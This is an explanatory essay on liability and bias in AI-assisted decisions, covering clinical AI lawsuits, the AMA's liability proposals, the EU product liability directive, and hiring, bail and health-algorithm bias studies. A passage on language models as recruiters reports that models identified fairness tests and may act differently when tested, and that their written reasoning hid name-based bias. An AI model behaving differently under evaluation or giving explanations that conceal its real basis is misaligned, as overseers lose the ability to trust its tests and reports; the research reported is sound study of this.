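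Federal law can also block product liability claims against the manufacturer of a clinical AI tool, but how much protection the manufacturer gets depends on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the tool. In 2008, the US Supreme Court gave this protection to devices that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval. Most AI devices have instead come through a lighter process, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and they get much less protection. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm* is therefore too broad in warning that claims can be blocked if the FDA regulates a tool.

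The patient may also find little evidence about how well the tool works. According to the website AI Standard of Care, a 2025 study of 691 FDA-cleared devices found that fewer than 2% cited a randomised trial in their FDA submissions and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. This is also a problem for the radiologist, who had to decide how far to trust the tool.

### The Alabama licence

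*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a wrongful death case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023, involved software that screened for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

A contract between two companies can be evidence of who was supposed to make the medical decision, even though patients do not sign it and it cannot normally take away their right to sue. By that reasoning, a developer can reduce its own risk by requiring a human in the loop, whether or not that human can catch the tool's mistakes.

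Physicians' organisations insist that the doctor makes the final decision because only a doctor can answer for it. This position has helped to give AI developers a defence, since their lawyers can use the same reasoning to argue that the doctor is responsible when a patient is harmed.

Courts elsewhere may not follow Alabama. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that "you can't just hold the end user responsible" and that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy.

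### Lawyers and accountants

Lawyers who file court papers with invented citations have had little success blaming the software. In the leading US case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited six cases in a brief that ChatGPT had made up, and they stood by the cases after the court questioned them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He said that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool for help but must make sure their filings are accurate.

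The American Bar Association took a similar view in its formal guidance of July 2024. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do, but they don't have to become experts in AI. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task.

By November 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with AI-invented material. Many involved people representing themselves, who have no professional licence at risk. But many others involved lawyers who did not check what they signed, even though they knew they would have to answer for it. These cases show that being accountable is not enough to make people check. The total doesn't rule out that sanctions have some effect, because AI use was also growing.

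Holding these lawyers responsible is fair because a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or two. A radiologist has no such quick way to check whether a faint shadow is cancer, and if he disagrees with the tool, he may not find out for months whether he was right. The sanctions cases are therefore a poor guide to how responsible professionals should be when they cannot easily check the advice.

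Wagner (2026), an accountant, argues in *AI Can Model Behavior — But It Can’t Bear Responsibility* that an AI system has "no license to revoke" and no reputation to damage, so an accountant has to take responsibility for the outcome. He thinks this personal exposure makes people more sceptical and more careful about documenting their reasons. He adds that regulators look at the documents and the rationale, and assess whether the accountant exercised reasonable judgment.

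Under US auditing standards, the partner in charge is responsible for the audit, including the staff's work, and cannot pass that responsibility to software. The partner has to plan the audit, supervise the people and tools involved, and look closely where the risk is high, but does not check every invoice. Staff test samples, other staff review the tests, and the partner signs an opinion on accounts with millions of entries she has never seen. Sign-off in accounting is therefore good evidence that a named person should answer for the work, but it gives rather weak support for having that person make each decision.

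Firms sometimes answer as well. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after readers found references that did not exist. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report, which was worth about A$440,000. This was consulting work, not an audit, but the government dealt with the firm and did not have to work out which employee or tool had made the mistake.

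### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They misunderstood what was happening and stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' serious mistakes. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with less practice flying by hand and returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

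The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, is a more mixed example. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian in time, and they criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber settled with her family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been watching her phone. But anyone who monitors a car for hours while it drives well is likely to lose concentration, and Uber was better able than she was to plan for that.

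A crumple zone is in a sense the opposite of a responsibility gap, because somebody does get blamed, though unfairly. A gap can lead to a crumple zone if people who want someone to blame settle on the operator.

How well the crumple zone idea fits a medical case depends on what the doctor could have known. The radiologist had the scan in front of him and is trained to read it, so calling him a crumple zone would be too generous. Bettelheim describes cases in which the doctor has much less control. An AI system might misjudge how urgent a patient's condition is without the attending doctor knowing, or make a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis when the doctor can't check what information it used.

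Some doctors want a more formal record of human approval. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) proposes that no AI recommendation should carry authority without "explicit, documented human attestation". It also calls for clear labels on AI-generated content, defined expectations for clinicians' review, and records showing that they engaged with the content meaningfully. This benefits patients if hospitals give doctors the time and information to do it, but if hospitals only add a box to tick, the main effect is to create signed records that the developer's lawyers can use.

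Naming an accountable human can protect both clients and vendors. A patient with a strong claim may not care whether the doctor's insurer or the developer's pays her, and the doctor is easier to find and sue, so having a named doctor benefits her.

Future patients may do worse if each injured patient sues only her own radiologist. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same tool, and it tends to miss nodules close to the chest wall. Courts would see a series of individual mistakes, perhaps years apart and in different states. The developer would pay nothing and have less reason to fix the tool. The radiologists could not fix it, and most would never hear of the other cases. A claim against the developer would be more likely to uncover the pattern, and would put the cost on the party that can correct it.

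So holding a named person responsible protects clients when that person could have prevented the harm. If they couldn't have, the injured client may still be compensated, but mostly at the expense of someone who can't prevent similar harm in the future.

### What doctors, hospitals and device makers want

The AMA's brief of October 29, 2026 is largely an attempt to shield physicians from blame for failures in AI systems. The AMA divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, according to who had authority over the relevant decision, who had access to the relevant information, and who could have prevented the harm. According to the summary in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA reasons that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of AI's development and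 deployment is outside their control.

In the case of the missed cancer, responsibility might fall on the developer if its own testing had shown that the tool missed nodules near the chest wall and it told no one, because it had the information and could have prevented the harm. If it told the hospital but the hospital never passed the warning on, responsibility might move to the hospital. If the radiologist knew about the weakness and barely glanced at that part of the scan, responsibility might be mostly his. The three tests will not always agree. For example, a hospital may have the authority to switch off a tool but lack the data to know that it should.

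The brief also criticizes vendor indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses. If a hospital agrees to cover a developer's losses, a patient could win a case against the developer and the hospital would still pay. However responsibility is divided, developers' incentives won't change much if they can transfer the cost back to hospitals by contract.

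In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product and its use leads to harm, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible.

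This shifts the emphasis from an earlier AMA statement, quoted in Medical Economics, which said physicians' liability should be limited but should also follow "current legal approaches to medical liability". Physicians had been uneasy about new duties for some time. Law360 reported that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, worried that doctors would be held liable under a new federal rule against discrimination in health care and under guidance for state medical boards.

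The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when a hospital makes them use a tool whose inputs they cannot check. Making them pay damages would prevent little harm, because they could not have done anything differently. But such a shield has some problems.

It could make the double bind worse. The shield would presumably cover a doctor who follows the tool, since that is using it as intended, but it might not cover one who overrules it. Doctors would then have another reason to follow advice they think is wrong, unless legislators also protected those who overruled a tool for good, documented reasons.

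Patients could also end up with nobody to sue. The AMA wants developers to take on the liability that physicians give up, but legislators might protect physicians without making developers liable. In a state that follows Alabama, the developer could then argue that the doctor made the final decision, while the doctor could claim the new legal protection.

The shield is also in tension with the argument that doctors must stay in control because they are accountable. If a doctor cannot be liable for an AI recommendation she approves, her approval provides less of the accountability that was supposed to justify requiring it. The AMA could reasonably reply that she would still have to explain the decision to her patient, that a licensing board could still discipline her, and that the shield would not cover careless use. But the AMA would then be accepting that one person can approve a decision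 while another party pays for the harm, which people who want AI to decide alone also argue.

Hospitals agree with the AMA that developers should do more. Bettelheim reports that they generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in systems whose inner workings they can't see. They are less likely to welcome the AMA's idea that they should answer for tools they make mandatory. According to Tanner, Anderson told a health summit in New York that many health systems are in a standoff with the leading AI companies over who will "be responsible and control the agents". Hospitals particularly fear that an AI agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Utah is considering shared liability, and at least one company testing AI prescription renewals there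 has bought malpractice insurance.

AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep using its current approaches to evaluate devices that include generative AI. It also opposes requirements to monitor products already on sale if they add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. That objection is fair for low-risk products, but patients and doctors will often have no way to learn about a weakness like the one near the chest wall unless somebody collects the results. The FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, but the agency oversees only software that counts as a medical device, so much of the AI in hospitals would fall outside the framework.

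### Software under the new EU directive

The European Union is about to make developers easier to sue. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The previous directive dates from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

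The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs inside a device or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Liability is strict, so the patient with the missed cancer would not have to prove that the developer was careless. She would still have to prove that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury.

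Several provisions deal with problems that she would face in the United States:

- If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, once she has shown that they are likely. The developer can then try to rebut this.
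- A developer can be liable for defects that arise after the sale, for example through an update or through what the system goes on to learn, as long as the product remains under the developer's control.
- A developer cannot exclude or limit its liability to her by contract.
- A third party's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes her, although the developer may be able to recover some of the money from that third party.

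The last two would probably have made the Alabama defence useless. A licence that leaves final decisions to doctors could still help establish the tool's purpose, and therefore how safe people could expect it to be. But if the tool was defective and contributed to the death, the developer could not avoid paying by showing that a doctor made the final decision. With that legal protection gone, hospitals could decide on medical grounds whether to keep a human in the loop.

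Developers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. A tool that meets people's reasonable expectations is not defective just because it missed one nodule. A patient harmed despite a good tool and a competent radiologist may still get no compensation under the directive.

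The directive leaves claims against doctors and hospitals to national law, so the double bind remains. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The directive also does not help everyone whom an AI system treats badly. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination or lost earnings alone do not give someone a claim. The accountant whom the hiring tool ranked 212th would therefore have to rely on discrimination law, and her first difficulty would be showing that the tool was biased.

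## Are human professionals less biased than AI systems?

Human professionals are not generally less biased than AI systems. Large US employers contact applicants with distinctively Black names less often than comparable applicants with White names, while most language models released since 2024 show no such gap or slightly favour the Black applicants. But other AI systems have disadvantaged Black patients and job applicants on a large scale, and some language models change their medical advice or salary estimates depending on the identity of the person described. This evidence doesn't justify giving professionals control over AI on the ground that they are generally fairer, or treating software as neutral. These findings concern people and systems that decide alone, but people who take advice from a biased system may adopt its bias.

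### Where the bias comes from

Stereotypes are a familiar source of bias in people. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a sample of White medical students and residents, half of whom held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who held these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

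People are also inconsistent and get tired. A judge may treat similar defendants differently on different days, and a recruiter probably reads her 300th file less carefully than her tenth. This isn't bias in itself, since a tired recruiter may be careless with everyone. But someone short of time or attention is more likely to rely on a first impression, which can easily come from a stereotype.

An AI system can pick up bias from its data. A hiring tool trained on a company's past decisions may reproduce the prejudices behind them, and a model trained on data from few people in some group may be less accurate for that group. Developers can also introduce bias by training a system to predict the wrong thing, such as a patient's medical costs when they want to know how ill the patient is.

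Names are another source of bias, because a model can use them as signals of race or sex. Deleting them may not prevent this. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés and found that language models inferred race from colleges such as Morehouse, where most students are Black.

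Language models don't get tired, but they can be inconsistent. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of exact repeats. So if a model's answer changes when a researcher replaces "man" with "woman", the researcher still has to check how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same.

### Matched applications

To measure discrimination in hiring, researchers send employers fictitious applications with comparable qualifications. They randomly assign each application a name that employers will read as either White or Black, then count the replies. Because the assignment is random, a consistent gap in replies shows the effect of the name. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* explains that similar experiments usually signal age through a birth date or work experience.

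In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known early US experiment on racial bias in hiring. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

The largest such study is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by Kline, Rose and Walters. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received four pairs of applications, with a Black name and a White name in each pair. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9%.

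The gap varied widely between companies. The most biased fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated. A follow-up paper in 2024 named and graded 97 of the companies. According to Michigan Public (2024), the worst called back White applicants about 24% more often than Black applicants.

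In the Kline experiment, men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. In *Getting a Foot in the Door*, Park and Oh (2025) combined 37 US experiments with 243,202 applications and also found no significant gender discrimination overall, although the results varied by occupation. Applicants over 40 were slightly less likely to hear back in the Kline experiment, by 0.6 percentage points.

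Racial discrimination in hiring also occurs outside the United States. Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023) describes a cross-country comparison in which applicants of colour had to send about 50% more applications per callback than White applicants.

These experiments measure only employers' first contact with applicants. Some of the employers may have used screening software, but Kline and colleagues think it is unlikely to explain the differences between companies, because the gaps were similar regardless of which outside firm ran a company's hiring website.

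People can look fairer in a laboratory than in the field. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI advice. The field results are safer to rely on because the employers, unlike these participants, did not know they were in a study.

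### Bail in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, found that US judges were 3.6 percentage points more likely to require money bail from Black defendants than from White ones. The gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the cases might differ. The researchers therefore looked at defendants whom judges had almost detained but released. If judges applied the same standard to everyone, the White and Black defendants in this group should have had equal rates of misconduct before trial. The White defendants had a higher rate, which suggests that judges had been more lenient with them.

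In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to test whether an algorithm could do better than judges. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, so the algorithm predicted that from the charge and the defendant's record, without using race.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. One way the researchers got around this problem was to start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released. They used the algorithm to choose more defendants to jail from this group, until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They knew how everyone in the group had behaved after release, so they could compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judge's.

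"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that an algorithm for pretrial release decisions could reduce "crime", which in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court, by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The reduction in crime was nearly as large when the algorithm had to release defendants of all races at equal rates. Inconsistency seems to have caused some of the judges' errors, because even a model that imitated the judges' usual decisions did better than the judges.

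These are simulated results, and a judge may have good reasons that the data don't record. In 2019, New York City introduced a new release assessment that researchers at the University of Chicago helped develop, but judges still make the decisions.

### A health algorithm with the wrong target

Hospitals and insurers use software to pick out patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

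The program predicted future health costs without using race, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program predicted costs well, so an ordinary accuracy check might not have found the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation would have approved cost as a reliable measure. People made the mistake of treating cost as need.

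Obermeyer and his colleagues then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. With this version, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% lower. Experts have also had to correct older clinical formulas, some of which used race explicitly. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 to stop considering race when interpreting lung tests.

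### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can give language models almost the same test that Kline and colleagues gave employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, matched fictitious candidates to about 6,000 real job postings and asked 14 models whether to call each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether they had a Black or White name. Some of their results appear below, next to the field result for employers.

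| Who decides | Gap in contact or callback rate |
|---|---|
| Large US employers | 2.1 points in favour of White names |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 points in favour of White names |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.6 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 0.7 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | No significant gap |

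No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Preferring Black or female applicants over others with identical qualifications is still bias under the definition used here. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then brought the models closer to neutrality, but they did not test this explanation. The comparison with employers is imperfect because the models saw only a short structured profile and could answer only yes or no.

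*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage, changing only the names. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names had an advantage of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, too small to be significant after that correction. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race or sex.

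These reassuring results came from short prompts. Karvonen and Marks found that models which seemed fair in a simple test became biased when the prompt included a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models gave neutral explanations in their written reasoning, which did not reveal the bias.

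Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names, the models ranked them all equal. When later asked to describe the purpose of such a request in their own words, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, which hid the purpose better.

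Bias can also depend on the decision, so a model could invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Estimates for men were 0.98% to 2.82% higher than for women with the same work history. The male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", so gender was not the only difference between them. In follow-up tests with identical adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised some models' estimates.

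The type of model also matters. Norton describes an earlier University of Washington test of three models that score how well a résumé matches a job description. The models favored White male names over Black male names in all 27 comparisons. An employer can't assume its screening tool is fair just because a recent chatbot did well.

*Bias in the Tails* (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries and found that changing the name could change how a model evaluated the same content, although no group was consistently disadvantaged. A name can therefore still affect an individual's chances, in a way that is closer to a human recruiter's inconsistency than to prejudice.

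### Language models as doctors

Young and Matthews report that doctors in the United States give minority patients less treatment for pain than they give White patients. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

Young and Matthews gave language models cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. Their larger study covered 17 models, and none of its 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. For pain ratings, they could rule out a difference of one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less certain, and in the smaller of their two studies they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

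The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's race. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of answers from one model setup and 93% of answers from another. A patient might reasonably worry more about which model the hospital bought than about how her race would affect its answers.

Other tests have found serious bias. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which nine language models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, while low-income patients were more often advised to have no further tests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more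 often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, without clinical justification.

These findings don't contradict the pain results, because the tests covered different models, decisions and identities. Young and Matthews mention a triage study with a similar pattern, in which models changed patients' priority in harmful ways based on homelessness and psychiatric history but not race. Developers may have worked harder to remove the biases that people test for most often.

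AI systems may be biased by a patient's identity even when the patient doesn't state it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models inferred who users were from how they wrote, and gave different medical advice, legal information and salary recommendations as a result.

### The same bias everywhere

Suppose 100 accountants with career breaks apply to the same ten companies, and each company interviews 20 of them, for a total of 200 interviews. If each company has its own recruiter who chooses independently, about 89 of the accountants will get at least one interview. If all ten companies use a tool that picks the same 20, the other 80 will get none.

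In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model for each position recommended some applicants. Employers usually rejected the rest.

Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. This gives an impact ratio of 0.90. US regulators may investigate when the ratio is below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications submitted by Black applicants. The vendor had tried to remove bias from its models, and the games did not ask about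 race.

The models also tended to reject the same individuals. Among people who applied to 10 positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than chance would explain. A simulation suggested that applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to reduce this risk below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues found no such pattern in data from the Kline experiment, where employers' decisions looked independent. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would often reject the same people.

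In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared algorithm is less harmful than it seems. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whether or not companies share an algorithm. Once one company hires its top candidate, the next company has to choose someone else. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when it comes from a single algorithm.

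This is a good reply to the claim that a shared algorithm excludes more people. It is a weaker reply if the same people are rejected every time they look for work, since a year without a job is much worse than a month.

Human biases may also vary less than the argument for human variety assumes. Kline and colleagues' results were consistent with none of the 108 employers they studied favouring Black names. A Black applicant who tries another company may find less bias, but probably won't find a bias in their favour to make up for it. Variety gives better protection against sex discrimination, because some employers favour women and others favour men.

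### Correcting a model and correcting a person

If the accountant ranked 212th suspects that the tool penalised her for the four years she spent as a carer, the developer can rerun her file without the gap to see whether her rank changes, and can repeat the test for thousands of other applicants. A recruiter who has read her file can't forget it and judge it afresh. Kline and colleagues needed up to 1,000 applications to measure bias at one company, and still could not tell which recruiters were responsible.

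Developers can also reduce the bias they find. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns inside several models that corresponded to race and sex, then shifted them to a neutral midpoint while the models ran. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than one, with little loss of general ability. Telling the models not to discriminate had failed in the realistic tests. But shifting the patterns requires access to a model's internal workings, which a company that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

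People are harder to change than AI systems. In 2019 Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 studies of attempts to alter people's unconscious associations and found little evidence that altering them changed behaviour. Employers may do better by changing how they hire. In the Kline experiment, companies that called applicants from a central number had much smaller racial gaps, although this doesn't prove that centralising caused the difference.

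A shared system can also make legal action more effective. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to many employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. If the claims succeed, one change to the software could help applicants at many companies, though an uncorrected error would affect just as many people.

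None of this happens unless someone tests the system in the right way. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' actual illnesses, which required medical records as well as the algorithm's output. Changing a patient's race would not have revealed the bias, because race was not among the algorithm's inputs.

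## Do human reviewers notice and correct biased AI advice?

Reviewers mostly do not. In two large experiments, people who reviewed biased recommendations about applicants repeated much of the bias in their own decisions, although reviewers in one experiment had been warned that the system could lead them to discriminate. The best contrary evidence comes from child protection, where experienced workers overrode wrong risk scores and produced a smaller racial gap than the software would have produced alone. Those workers had information about each family that the software lacked, and they had learned to make the decision without the software.

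### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. To get behaviour for an AI to predict, the researchers first had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. The same people also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

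The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used each person's gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

Next, 1,411 recruiters and bankers each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their choices had completed, or how much that person had repaid. About a third of the professionals got no advice, a third got advice from a fair AI and a third from a generic one. The generic AI discriminated openly, showing users a good grade beside "male" and a bad one beside "female". The instructions also warned users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is a clearer warning than real recruiters usually get.

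The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and both kinds received similar fairness ratings from their users afterwards.

Even this slight influence changed whom the professionals chose. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the group's conference paper, reports that professionals without advice favoured women over men. With the fair AI, professionals favoured neither, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The longer report finds this reversal among male professionals. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

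The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, and German professionals who used it still preferred Germans. It gave no grade for gender or nationality, so it could only draw attention to other characteristics. That may have been enough to reduce gender bias because the professionals had rated gender the least important characteristic, while nationality mattered more to them.

Overruling the advice also lowered the bankers' returns. They got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, with or without AI, and would have got 120 by always following the generic AI or 115 by always following the fair one. These figures probably overstate how good the models were, because the models were trained on the same applicants. Still, human review seems to have lost most of the benefit of the advice while letting some of its bias through.

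The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, or complained that they never found out whether their choices had turned out well. A recruiter may therefore notice a bias but not correct it because she doesn't think that's her job.

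### Choosing from a biased shortlist

The University of Washington experiment mentioned earlier mainly tested what happens when the advice is biased. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people in the United States through an online research platform. Most had little or no hiring experience.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so that the researchers could discard answers from people who weren't paying attention. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

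Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with three sets of simulated AI recommendations. One set was neutral, one had a moderate bias and one had a severe bias, in which the AI recommended only White or only non-White candidates. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst:

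| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. The results for low-status jobs were similar. Participants who called the advice poor still largely followed it. Those who called the advice unimportant mostly ignored a severe bias towards White candidates for high-status jobs, but a severe bias in the opposite direction changed their choices about as much as it changed other participants' choices. They may have been watching for the familiar stereotype and missed a bias that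 reversed it.

Kyra Wilson, who led the study, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases" unless they were obvious. That is a little harsh, because the participants could hardly detect them. The four serious candidates were equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. Each participant also saw only one severely biased shortlist, which could not prove the tool was biased, because a fair tool that picked two of the four at random would pick two from the same racial group a third of the time.

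Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes. Many employers use it in training. The university reports that bias fell by 13% in this group. In the paper, taking the test first made participants about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Participants' test scores did not help predict whom they chose. If the test helped at all, it may have done so by reminding people about stereotypes shortly before they chose.

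The two experiments' results seem to conflict on how closely people follow advice because the experiments measured different things. The recruiters and bankers could see real differences between applicants and had money at stake in their choice, so they had reasons to depart from the advice. The participants in Washington's experiment had no good reason other than the AI's advice to prefer one qualified candidate to another.

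### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong. It became well known through studies of pilots in highly automated cockpits. It can cause errors of omission, such as when a radiologist overlooks a nodule because the software didn't mark it, and errors of commission, such as when an endocrinologist orders a biopsy of a harmless cyst because the software flagged it.

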